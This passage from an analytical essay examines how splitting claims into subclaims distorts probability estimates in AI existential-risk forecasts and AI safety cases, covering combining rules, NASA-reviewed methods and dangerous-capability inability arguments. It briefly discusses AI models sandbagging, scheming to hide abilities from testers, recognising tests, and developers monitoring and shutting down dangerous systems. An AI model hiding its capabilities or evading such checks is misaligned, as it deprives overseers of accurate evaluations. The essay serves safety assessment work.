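Another commenter defended splitting by pointing to forecasting practice. Forecasters tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as a border clash leading to war, and working through the steps usually corrects their estimates downwards. The longest chain this commenter remembered using had four steps. The correction helps when the unsplit estimate is too high, but Bensinger complained that this estimate was too low, in which case lowering it would make it worse.

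### What the superforecasters said about the whole and the parts

Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for the company Good Judgment to have superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, review the report. The forecasters gave a probability for each premise and for all six together. They worked alone at first, then discussed the questions as a team. Good Judgment then added the judgements of other superforecasters and collected final answers in May 2023.

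| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone (median) | Superforecasters, May 2023 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Premise 2 | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Premise 3 | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Premise 4 | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Premise 5 | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Premise 6 | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Stated overall estimate | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

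The last column looks like a clear case of the fallacy, since its overall estimate is five times the product of the premises' probabilities. In the column before it, the overall estimate is only a third of the product.

Multiplying the median answers can give a higher or lower result than taking the median of the forecasters' own products, even if every forecaster is coherent. Suppose three forecasters give two premises probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.1 and 0.9. The median for each premise is 0.5, so the medians multiply to 0.25, but the forecasters' own products are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, with a median of 0.09. If they instead give 0.9 and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, and 0.3 and 0.3, the medians multiply to 0.09, while the median of their own products is 0.27. The gap in the table is therefore weak evidence of how any single forecaster reacted to the splitting. The survey may also have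 influenced the answers, because it described the multiple-stage fallacy and asked whether the forecasters' products differed from their direct estimates.

The superforecasters also estimated the risk in two steps. They gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence will exist by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control systems by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than ten times the six-premise product. The number of steps is only one possible explanation for the difference, because the two-step estimate also covers 130 more years and defines the systems differently.

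Splitting the argument into premises showed where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree, which their totals of 1% and 5% don't show. The superforecasters thought the first three premises together were twice as probable as he did (42% against 21%), but the last three together far less probable (0.5% against 25%). Their disagreement over premise 6 may not be about forecasting, since whether it is catastrophic for AI systems to replace humans in power is partly an ethical question. Carlsmith says that the superforecasters' arguments did not move him much, though he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

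Their figure can't be taken as the correct answer either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which superforecasters and subject specialists argued about threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group materially changed the other's mind.

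### Twelve reviewers and one column of products

Individual answers avoid the problem with medians. Twelve reviewers listed by Carlsmith, including Soares and Lifland, gave overall estimates ranging from 0.00002% to above 77%. Nine of them also gave a single figure for each of the six premises. For eight of the nine, the overall estimate almost exactly equals the product of the six figures, so it was probably calculated from them and cannot serve as a separate judgement. The ninth gave an overall estimate of 65%, although his six figures multiply to 44%. He was one of the reviewers who had raised the multiple-stage fallacy as a concern.

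Some reviewers also gave extreme probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad gave premise 3 a probability of 0.1% and premise 5 a probability of 0.5%, and those two numbers are almost the entire reason his total is so small. A tendency toward middling answers cannot explain his estimate or Soares's.

Reviewers who rated one premise high tended to rate the others high too. A blogger converted the reviewers' probabilities to log odds, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1, and then correlated their answers for each pair of premises. Six premises make 15 pairs, and 13 of the correlations were positive. If the correlations were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of two or fewer negative ones would be 0.4%.

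The blogger warned readers to put almost no trust in this result. The correlations are not independent, because each premise appears in five of them. There were only about a dozen reviewers, and the blogger left one out. Soares had given one figure for several premises, and the blogger divided it evenly among them, which necessarily makes Soares's answers move together. The blogger also admitted wondering whether the post would have included the result if it had come out the other way.

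Even if the pattern is real, it could come from reviewers who never fully imagined the earlier premises coming true, or from reviewers who conditioned correctly but hold different general views, for instance about how well governments handle disasters. The pattern does help explain why the totals differ so much. When a reviewer's six answers are all above or all below average, multiplying them compounds the differences instead of letting some cancel.

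### Twenty-four ways to fail

Pessimists have faced the same accusation. In an online dialogue between two invented characters, Doomimir and Simplicia, Doomimir argues that perhaps two dozen things will change when AI systems become too powerful for people to correct. Developers might anticipate three quarters of these changes, but some of their solutions will not work the first time, and the other changes will take them by surprise. Doomimir concludes that the systems will almost certainly be dangerous.

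Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy with the sides switched. Suppose the correct probability that everything goes well is 0.9, and someone splits this into 24 subclaims that all have to hold. Assigning 0.95 to each gives 0.95²⁴, or about 0.29. To get 0.9, they would have to assign about 0.996 to each, which sounds absurdly confident for a new technology. Doomimir's list can therefore inflate the risk, just as a long list of routes to disaster can.

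The example assumes the 0.9, so it is not evidence of how safe the systems will be. Simplicia treats the need for 0.996 on each subclaim as a sign that the subclaims are not independent, which does not follow, since 24 well-tested parts could each be that reliable independently. Her better argument is that someone could have "proved" that image generators would never produce pleasing pictures by listing everything they must get right, such as hands, birds and colour combinations. Those abilities turned out to come largely from the same training, so they arrived together. If the safety of an AI system after it becomes powerful depends mainly on one thing, such as whether its training generalises to new situations, then listing 24 changes adds very little to the doubt about that one thing.

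One reader of the dialogue objected that developers improved image generators over several versions, and nothing terrible happened when a picture came out badly. Doomimir's scenario allows only one try. Another reader proposed looking at the record of the team building the system. If the team fixed problems A, B and C only after noticing each one, it is less likely to prevent problem D before it appears, so the later subclaims should get lower probabilities than the first. If the team prevented every earlier problem, the later subclaims should get higher probabilities.

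## How the combining rules used in safety cases respond to splitting

Carlsmith and his reviewers disagreed about the probabilities of the premises, but almost all of them multiplied those probabilities together. Safety engineers have several other rules for calculating confidence in a claim from confidence in its subclaims. When an assessor splits a subclaim and gives each part the original subclaim's confidence, some of these rules lower confidence in the claim, some can raise it, and some leave it unchanged.

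### Three subclaims and seven answers

Bloomfield and Rushby compare the rules using a claim with three subclaims, where an assessor's confidence in the subclaims is 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. In the formulas, c₁, c₂ and c₃ are these confidences, and d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the corresponding doubts of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20.

| Rule | Confidence in the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃), or 0 if that is negative | 0.55 |
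| Product | c₁ × c₂ × c₃ | 0.612 |
| Conditional chain | c₁ × P(S₂ given S₁) × P(S₃ given S₁ and S₂) | 0.761 |
| Average | (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) / 3 | 0.85 |
| Weighted average | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ | 0.865 |
| Containment | the largest of c₁, c₂ and c₃ | 0.90 |
| Product of doubts | 1 − d₁ × d₂ × d₃ | 0.997 |

The chain uses conditional probabilities of 0.89 and 0.95 for the second and third subclaims, and the weighted average uses weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The calculation in the source's table swaps the last two confidences, which would give an average of 0.86. The sum of doubts leaves a doubt of 0.45 in the claim, 150 times the 0.003 left by the product of doubts.

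The results differ so much partly because confidence in a subclaim means different things in different rules. In the product, the sum of doubts and the chain, the subclaims are different statements that must all be true. The product is exact if the subclaims are independent, and the chain is exact if its conditional probabilities are right. The sum of doubts is conservative however the subclaims are related, because it assumes the worst case, in which no two are ever false together and their doubts add up.

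In the product of doubts, the subclaims are separate lines of evidence for one statement. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is the statement that a program contains no unreachable code, which is code that never runs in normal use but that a fault might trigger. Testing alone gives 95% confidence, and static analysis (examining the program without running it) gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the confidence is 99.5%. The containment rule applies when static analysis removes only doubts that testing has already removed, so the confidence stays at 95%.

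In the averaging rules, each subclaim covers a different situation. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system with two hazards, where 60% of the risk comes from the first hazard alone, 30% from the second alone, and 10% from everything else, including both at once. If confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%, the average weighted by share of risk is 90.5%.

If the weights are the probabilities of meeting each situation, 90.5% is the probability that the system copes with whichever one it meets. The probability that it would cope with all three is at most 80%, the lowest of the three figures, and is 68% if they are independent. A claim that a model gives no serious help with any kind of attack is true only if every subclaim is true, so an average would overstate confidence in it. Bloomfield and Rushby require every subclaim to be true, but they check this separately,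 before calculating any probabilities.

### Replacing one subclaim with ten

One way to test how each rule responds to splitting is to replace a subclaim that has confidence c and doubt d with k pieces, keep the other subclaims unchanged, and calculate the confidence the pieces need for the result to stay the same.

When a subclaim held with confidence c is split, both the product rule and the chain rule require the confidences in the pieces to multiply to c. If k pieces have equal confidence, each needs the kth root of c. If each piece keeps the original confidence c, together they contribute c to the power k, and the result is too low. A coherent assessor's confidences always multiply to c under the chain rule, which takes each confidence on the assumption that the earlier pieces are true, but under the product rule they do so only if the pieces are independent.

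**Sum of doubts.** Splitting a subclaim leaves the result unchanged only if the doubts in the pieces add up to d, which means d/k for each of k equal pieces. If every piece keeps the original doubt d, the result falls by a further (k − 1) × d. Even a coherent assessor can get a lower result, because the sum counts any overlap between the doubts more than once, as it did for the four kinds of cyberattack.

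**Average.** Suppose there were n subclaims with an average confidence of A. After the split there are n − 1 + k of them, and if the pieces have an average confidence of m, the new result is

(nA − c + km) / (n − 1 + k)

Setting this equal to A and solving for m gives

m = [c + (k − 1) × A] / k

For the average to stay the same after a subclaim is split, the pieces need a confidence between that of the original subclaim and the average of all the subclaims, and closer to the average when there are many pieces. Nothing about the pieces themselves would justify that figure. If they keep the original confidence, the average moves towards it, so splitting the strongest subclaim raises the average and splitting the weakest lowers it.

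**Weighted average.** For the overall confidence to stay the same after a split, the weights of the pieces must add up to the original subclaim's weight, and the weighted average of their confidences must equal c, the original subclaim's confidence. Both conditions hold if the assessor divides the original weight among the pieces and gives each piece confidence c.

The product-of-doubts rule multiplies the doubts in the pieces. If a claim with doubt d is split into k equal pieces, each piece must have a doubt of the kth root of d, which is much larger than d, for the product to equal d. If every piece keeps the original claim's confidence, the calculated confidence is too high.

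**Containment.** The strongest piece must have the same confidence as the old subclaim, if that subclaim was the strongest.

The next table applies the test to the example above, with the 0.90 subclaim split into ten equal pieces.

| Rule | Result before the split | Result if each piece keeps 0.90 | Confidence each piece needs for no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 0.55 | 0 | 0.990 |
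| Product | 0.612 | 0.237 | 0.990 |
| Conditional chain | 0.761 | 0.295 | 0.990 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.888 | 0.855 |
| Weighted average, old weight shared | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.90 |
| Containment | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Product of doubts | 0.997 | almost 1 | 0.206 |

The right confidence for each piece depends on whether the assessor has split a claim or the evidence for it. If ten narrower claims together make up the old subclaim, each must be at least as probable as the old one, because the old one is true only when all ten are. A figure of 0.990 makes sense for each of these claims. If the assessor instead divides one set of tests into ten smaller sets that all support the same statement, each set usually justifies less confidence than the whole did, and 0.206 makes sense. An assessor who writes 0.90 for every piece out of habit will get too low a result after splitting a claim and multiplying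 the confidences. The same habit gives too high a result after splitting evidence and multiplying the doubts, and a large safety case could contain both errors.

An author can also choose whether the new pieces replace the old subclaim or sit one level below it as support. The product, the sum of doubts and the product of doubts give the same result either way, but the plain average does not. If the ten pieces sit under the old subclaim, they average 0.90 and the claim stays at 0.85, but if they replace it, the claim rises to 0.888. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise the product and the sum of doubts because their results largely don't depend on the shape of the argument, though this is an advantage for anyone worried about arbitrary choices in drawing the diagram.

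### Twelve methods examined at NASA

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve published methods for NASA. Five used Bayesian belief networks, in which software updates the probabilities of linked variables together. Six used theories that keep separate scores for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and one used weighted averages. They repeated each method's worked example where they could, then changed the inputs and looked for implausible results, which they found for nine methods. Of the other three, two had no example they could repeat and one had an example that was not suited to plausible changes, so the study doesn't show that these three give plausible results.

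Three of the methods gave substantially different results depending on how an analyst divided the hazards. The clearest case is Shuichiro Yamamoto's weighted-average method, which scores claims from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied). Graydon and Holloway imagined a system with ten hazards. Nine score 2, and the tenth scores −1 because the only evidence about it is the responsible engineer's opinion that the system probably does not deal with it. The ten scores average 1.7. Averaging this with a score of 2 for the claim that the analysts have found all the significant hazards gives 1.85 for the safety of the system.

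Merging the nine well-handled hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, leaves two scores that average 0.5 and lowers the score for safety to 1.25. Splitting the merged hazard back into nine would raise the score again, so a developer using this method could hide a serious weakness by describing everything else in more detail.

Graydon and Holloway's second case, on a method by Anaheed Ayoub and colleagues that also averages over hazards with equal weights, contains an arithmetic error. With 21 hazards, one of them poorly supported, the belief that the system is safe is 0.765. After merging 19 of the hazards into one, Graydon and Holloway report a belief of 0.079 and conclude that the argument, accepted before, would now be rejected. But the three remaining hazards have scores of 0.8, 0.05 and 0.815, which average 0.555. The published figure matches the sum of these scores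 divided by 21 instead of 3. The fall from 0.765 to 0.555 still shows that the result depends on how the analyst divides the hazards, but it doesn't show that the verdict changes. Ayoub and colleagues reject an argument when its uncertainty is very high compared with the belief in it, and the corrected uncertainty is only about 0.07.

The third method, by Lukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski, multiplies beliefs when every subclaim has to hold. Graydon and Holloway applied it to a system with twenty hazards. The assessor was certain that the system handles four of them, had very high confidence about thirteen, and had high confidence about three. The result was very low confidence that the system is safe. It was the same for a system with almost no evidence about one hazard and certainty about the other nineteen.

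This result comes partly from the numbers the method assigns to verbal ratings. Its scale sets "very high confidence" at 0.8, before its software makes a further adjustment. Thirteen independent subclaims at 0.8 have only about a 5% chance of all being true, so a low result would be right if the assessor meant 0.8. But someone who says "very high confidence" about a hazard probably means closer to 0.99. Verbal scales of this kind limit the confidence an assessor can assign to each step, and multiplying the steps compounds the effect.

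Weighted averages could avoid the problem if analysts adjusted the weights whenever they divided a hazard. But Graydon and Holloway report that every example that assigned weights to hazards made them equal, and the papers did not explain how to choose the weights. People also tend to spread probability evenly over the options a question lists, which would push analysts toward equal weights.

Only two of the twelve methods came with any test on people. For one, 31 master's students judged simple arguments, and the method's answers differed from theirs by about as much as the students' repeated answers differed from each other, but the method had been tuned on the same students' answers. For the other, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed after a presentation that the method would make assessments more accurate. Neither study tested whether results change when an author divides the same claim differently.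 The two NASA researchers suggest testing this by having different people write acceptable arguments for the same system and checking whether the method gives the arguments similar confidence.

### Whether smaller pieces deserve less confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby restate the objection to averaging in terms of probabilities. If a claim has two subclaims, with confidence of 95% and 50%, the average is 72.5%. Replacing the first subclaim with ten smaller ones, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%. They call the example contrived and reply that an argument by situations normally divides in a natural way, so the number of subclaims is unlikely to be arbitrary. Where the author does have a choice, they say, the smaller pieces will deserve less confidence, as when a test campaign is divided into ten parts that each support less confidence than the whole.

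This reply is about splitting evidence, while the objection is about splitting a claim. Under the averaging formula, the ten pieces would each need a confidence of about 75% to keep the result at 72.5%. But if the old subclaim is true only when all ten pieces are true, each piece should have a confidence of at least 95%. Adjusting the confidences correctly therefore gives a result of at least 90.9%, which makes the distortion slightly worse.

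The reply also fails for the test campaign if the ten parts join the average. Suppose the parts are independent and together give 95% confidence by the product of doubts. Each part then gives about 26%. Averaging these ten with the other subclaim's 50% gives 28%, compared with 72.5% before the split. The result stays at 72.5% only if the author groups the ten parts under their own claim and combines them by the product of doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby's method permits this grouping, which prevents the distortion. Without the grouping, the lower confidence in each part would cause a new distortion.

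The reply also depends on assessors adjusting their estimates enough when the pieces get smaller, which is part of what is in dispute. Bloomfield and Rushby offer no evidence that they do, and the experiments described earlier are some evidence against it.

A weighted average is a better defence against the effect of splitting. If the assessor decides that each of the two original subclaims covers half of the risk, the ten pieces together get half of the weight and the result stays at 72.5%. An assessor should therefore set the weights for the broad subclaims before dividing them further, and then share each weight among the pieces. The weights of the broad subclaims are still judgements, but they no longer depend on the number of pieces.

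In Assurance 2.0, the calculation would also stop at the 50% subclaim, because assessors first decide whether each subclaim is true, and one with such low confidence would fail that check. This protects against the worst cases. But if the weak subclaim has 80% confidence and passes, the average is 87.5%, and it rises to 93.6% when the author splits the strong subclaim into ten. Bloomfield and Rushby propose using the numbers partly to find subclaims that are true but weakly supported. An assessor can still do that by looking at each figure, but the overall average becomes less informative as the strong parts of the argument contain more subclaims.

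### Multiplication in the new method

Until 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby used the product of confidences and the sum of doubts throughout an argument. They reasoned that every subclaim must be true, so the confidences should combine like those of any statements that must all hold. In their report of December 2025 they stopped recommending either rule for general use, because the calculated confidence in the top claim was always very low and hardly reflected how the argument worked. Their revised report of March 2026 still presents the new method as an addition to logical checks and a search for objections.

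They still recommend multiplying confidences when each subclaim assumes that the earlier ones are true, as in the claim that a developer can shut down a dangerous system within seven days. They keep the sum of doubts as a cautious lower limit on confidence when nobody knows how the subclaims are related, and they keep both rules as warning signs. For subclaims linked in complicated ways, they recommend a Bayesian belief network.

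Averaging avoids the low figures that the old rules gave, but it can hide doubt. Ten independent subclaims, each necessary and with a confidence of 0.90, have a 35% chance of all being true, but their average is 0.90 and would still be 0.90 with a hundred of them. If a safety claim needs every subclaim, averaging therefore overstates confidence, which is more dangerous than understating it.

Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby attached little meaning to the absolute figures from their older method and wanted people to use them only for comparison. Splitting makes comparison unreliable too. If one developer divides a claim into five subclaims and another divides the same claim into fifty, their figures may differ only because of the number of subclaims. It is safer to compare two versions of one argument that divide the claim in the same way but differ in their evidence.

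The new method also keeps some multiplication. After combining the subclaims, the assessor multiplies the result by the confidence in the sideclaim and can apply a further factor for the strength of the inference. In one example, confidence of 0.8 in a subclaim, 0.9 in the sideclaim and a factor of 0.95 gives 0.684. Inserting an intermediate claim with another factor of 0.95 lowers the result to 0.65. An argument with five levels, each with a sideclaim at 0.95, cannot give a confidence above 0.77 however strong its evidence is. Adding levels to an argument can therefore lower the calculated confidence, as adding subclaims did under the old rules.

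Sideclaims can make extra evidence appear to lower confidence. In the example of unreachable code, testing and static analysis together gave 99.5% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply by 90% confidence in the sideclaim that the two methods are diverse and independent enough, and get 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. The figure drops because the product leaves out the case where the sideclaim is false. If the two methods overlap completely, the testing still supports 95%, and including that case gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 99%.

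An adjustment factor does not generally correct for splitting. Bloomfield and Rushby let the assessor multiply the result of any step by a constant k, normally 1, if that seems desirable. If a 0.90 subclaim is split into ten pieces of 0.90 and these are multiplied, k would have to be about 2.6 to restore the original 0.90, and it would change with the number of pieces. An assessor could calculate k only by already knowing that the whole subclaim deserves 0.90, which would make the calculation from the pieces unnecessary.

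A belief network keeps the probabilities within one version of an argument coherent, but not from one version to the next. Bloomfield and Rushby show this by accident in an example about software testing. They suppose that the test oracle, which decides whether each test result is right, is correct with probability 95% if the program's specification is correct. They then add a variable for how easy the specification is to test. This is high with probability 95%, and the oracle is correct with probability 99% if it is high and 70% if it is low. Together these figures imply

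0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.976

The probability rises from 95% to 97.6% before anyone has learned anything about the specification. The paper describes its numbers as "plucked from the air", so the slip does not matter for its purpose. In a real safety case, an assessor who adds a variable should check that the new figures still average to the old one, or explain why they should not.

### Counting doubts and adding up evidence

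Splitting also affects some methods that avoid ordinary probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure called Baconian probability, in which the assessor lists reasons to doubt a claim and counts how many the evidence has resolved. Nine resolved out of ten is written 9|10, which does not mean a probability of 0.9. Dividing one of the resolved doubts into ten changes the count to 18|19, which looks better, while dividing the unresolved doubt into ten changes it to 9|19, which looks much worse. The proportion stays the same only if resolved and unresolved doubts are divided equally finely.

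*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) proposes calculating confidence through a whole argument with subjective logic, which represents an opinion as three numbers, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, that add up to 1. One of the methods that Graydon and Holloway examined uses a rule from this logic to combine opinions. Suppose a set of tests gives belief 0.70, disbelief 0.20 and uncertainty 0.10. If an assessor splits the tests into two halves and gives each half the same opinion, the combined figures are 0.74, 0.21 and 0.05, so the uncertainty falls by about half without any new tests.

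In this logic, belief divided by uncertainty measures the amount of evidence for a claim, and disbelief divided by uncertainty measures the amount against it. Combining two opinions adds these amounts. The original tests supply 7 units for the claim and 2 against, so each half of the tests should supply 3.5 and 1, or belief of 0.64, disbelief of 0.18 and uncertainty of 0.18. Combining the two halves then gives back the original opinion. The condition that each half holds half the evidence is easier to apply than the ones for guessed probabilities, because an assessor who divides 200 tests into two sets of 100 can see that it is met. It does not cover splitting a claim into narrower claims.

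### Proving each element in court

Civil courts have a similar problem, because a claimant usually has to show that each element of a claim is more likely true than not. The law professor David Schwartz and the philosopher Elliott Sober discuss a standard example in which a claimant proves each of three elements to a probability of 0.6. If the elements are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.216. A jury that tests each element separately will find for the claimant even though the whole claim is probably false, while a jury that multiplies the probabilities will reject the claim even though every element meets the standard. Testing elements separately also rewards splitting. An element with a probability of 0.4 fails, but if a lawyer could divide it into two independent elements with a probability of 0.63 each, both would pass. Claimants can rarely do this because the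 law fixes the list of elements, but a developer usually writes the list of subclaims in its own safety case. If a regulator required 95% confidence in every subclaim but set no requirement for the whole, a developer could get a claim that warranted only 60% confidence to pass by splitting it into ten equal steps.

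## Splitting and merging an argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability

A developer chooses the subclaims of an inability argument, and most of them concern the tests. A low score shows that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if the tests cover the right threats and resemble the real tasks, and the testers draw out the model's abilities and score the results correctly. An assessor can judge these conditions separately or together, and the two methods often give different levels of confidence.

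### The cyber template, level by level

The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues divides attacks into conventional and novel ones, and lists risk models below that division. Each risk model combines an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, a technical non-expert uses the system to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. The subclaim for that risk model is that the system does not raise the non-expert's ability to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice or above.

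Nobody can test this on real infrastructure, so Goemans and colleagues substitute capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. One set covers finding vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search. The testers can then run the model as an automated agent, let a person guide it, or give it to volunteers and measure how much they improve. The last part of the argument is about capability elicitation, the effort to draw out everything a model can do. Elicitation can fail because the testers did too little or because the model deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

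Each split needs a sideclaim, for instance that the list of risk models is complete. The template has eight sideclaims, and Goemans and colleagues assume three of them without evidence. One of the three, that conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks, is true by definition, because a novel attack is any attack that is not conventional. An assessor who gave it a confidence of 0.95 out of habit would wrongly lower the result by 5%. The other two could be false, including the assumption that too little effort and sandbagging are the only ways elicitation can fail.

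The layout also makes it easy to count a doubt twice. The sideclaim that the exercises are adequate splits at the next level into two parts, the choice of exercises and the pass marks. An assessor should give probabilities to the sideclaim or to its parts, but not to both.

In the template, Goemans and colleagues tell developers to evaluate at least the easiest risk models, because a system that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This limits how much a long list of subclaims lowers the calculated confidence. Suppose there are twenty risk models, and an assessor gives 0.90 to the subclaim for the easiest one. If that subclaim is true, the other nineteen might all be true with probability 0.98, so the confidence in all twenty is 0.88, only slightly lower than for the easiest one alone. This works only if tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the model. A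 model could fail at something a beginner finds easy and still do well at something harder, and then the other nineteen subclaims would need their own evidence.

The template assigns no probabilities to its claims. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true once the evidence supports it, and they suggest that later work attach probabilities and carry them up through the argument. They also keep the top claim qualitative because they think nobody could reliably check a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI.

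The template's conclusion no longer holds for the strongest models. In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical cyber level of its safety framework, so a safety argument for that model has to rely on safeguards. The template could still suit weaker models, and its levels also apply to other dangers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches a different way to split an inability claim, with one subclaim for each capability "red line" that the system must not cross.

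### Inability claims in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the company's tests before release, contains an inability claim about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known weapons (the CB-1 level) but not novel ones (CB-2).

The card's summary supports this claim by comparing Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The two models differed only modestly across Anthropic's tests. Opus 5.5 also did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1, and these weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. The claim about Opus 5.5 therefore depends on the claim about Mythos 5.1.

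The summary gives no probability for either claim. If an assessor were 90% confident that Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2, and 97% confident that Opus 5.5 is below it if Mythos 5.1 is, their confidence in both claims together would be 0.87. If each later model were compared only with the one before, at 97% each, the figure would fall to 0.77 after five comparisons. This drop reflects a real danger, not merely the number of steps, since five modest improvements can add up to a large one. Comparing the fifth model directly with Mythos 5.1 would replace five uncertain steps with one.

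MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the earlier judgement, describes the CB-2 question as whether the model would let a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel weapon. Anthropic used both automated tests and tests run by people, and MCNAIR points out how much the judgement depends on the tests run by people. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026.

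Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model with different levels of safeguards. A mistake in the Mythos 5.1 judgement would therefore affect the inability claim for three releases. But the safety of Opus 5.5 does not rest on inability alone, because Anthropic released it with the expanded biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.1.

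Anthropic also claims that Opus 5.5 is far from being able to substitute for its research scientists and engineers. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, asked separately whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It would be a mistake to multiply the confidence in the two answers as if they were steps in a chain, because either kind of acceleration could matter without the other.

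Anthropic reports that the findings from external testing were consistent with its own conclusion. METR had ten business days of access for its capability tests, used five tasks, and states that it did not aim to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. An assessor could count the external tests as a separate but fairly weak line of evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) splits an argument about misalignment, the danger that models pursue goals their developers did not intend, into eight main claims and grades them in words. One is an inability claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support this second claim, two graded "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely", so the claim has a stronger grade than any of its subclaims.

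That is reasonable if the four are separate lines of evidence for one statement, as in the product of doubts. If "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%, multiplying the four gives about 0.5%. But Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could undermine several lines of evidence at once. With a 5% chance of such a shared flaw, and a 20% chance of misalignment if the flaw exists, the total chance of misalignment is about 1.5%, three times as high. Splitting the evidence more finely would lower the 0.5% further but would not reduce the 1% that comes from the shared flaw.

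### Shutting down a system within seven days

Barrett and colleagues worked through the calculation for a fragment of the cyber template. They used illustrative probabilities and filled in the branch on novel attacks with hypothetical details, including a claim that the developer can detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days.

| Component | Confidence from the evidence | Confidence in the sideclaim | Product |
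|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| The developer revises the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the system offline within one further day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| The three steps follow each other without delay | – | 0.8 | 0.80 |

Multiplying the last column gives 0.17, which Barrett and colleagues round to 0.2. Adding the seven doubts instead gives 1.5, which would make the confidence −0.5, so Barrett and colleagues set it to 0. When each component is nearly certain, the two methods agree because small doubts hardly overlap. Both give the earlier figure of about 99.3% confidence in each component for the fragment to reach 95%.

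Bloomfield and Rushby recalculated the example without the sideclaim about delays and got 0.218. They argue that the product is exact here because the wording of the subclaims makes the probabilities conditional.

This answers the objection that the calculation ignores how the steps depend on each other. But 0.218 is the probability that the developer meets all three deadlines, and the claim only requires the whole process to take seven days or less. Splitting the seven days into deadlines of one, five and one made the claim stricter, because the developer could miss the first deadline and make up the time later. Suppose there is a 0.30 chance that detection takes a second day, a 0.6 chance that the revision then takes four days or fewer, and the same 0.56 chance of a prompt shutdown. This route adds 0.10, for a total of about 0.32. Barrett and colleagues also note that a faster revision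 would leave more time to take the system offline.

Leaving out the sideclaim about delays raised the result from 0.17 to 0.22, although the developer's procedures had not changed. Barrett and colleagues were referring to this effect when they said that more thorough cases tend to score lower. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise a figure by hand to reward an argument made in smaller, better-justified steps. Barrett and colleagues consider such adjustments ad hoc and subjective, and worry that they make assessments harder to reproduce and compare.

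The figures were more useful for deciding what to investigate. Two of the reasons to doubt the fragment are that past novel attacks went unnoticed for weeks and that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. Barrett and colleagues calculated that settling the doubt about detection in the developer's favour would raise confidence from 0.17 to 0.25, while settling the one about managers would raise it only to 0.20. They also judged the doubt about detection easier to investigate, so they ranked it first. This ranking depends on the differences between the figures, so it could be right even if 0.17 is far too low.

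They also tried having 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, estimate the probability that each of eight doubts from the cyber template was correct. If the copies disagreed too much, they answered again after seeing a summary of the previous round. Seven of the eight estimates fell between 62% and 73%. The estimate for the eighth doubt, that models scheme to hide their abilities from testers, was 19%.

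If the argument needed all eight doubts to be unfounded, and the doubts were independent, it would have about a 1 in 3,700 chance of holding. Barrett and colleagues don't make this calculation, and they expect further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of the doubts. A confirmed doubt also wouldn't always make the safety claim false. Still, it is suspicious that such different questions got such similar answers. On a separate set of forecasting questions, the method gave less extreme probabilities than the site Metaculus and was better calibrated. Its caution helped there, but multiplying eight answers together compounds it.

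### One claim in five pieces, in three and in one

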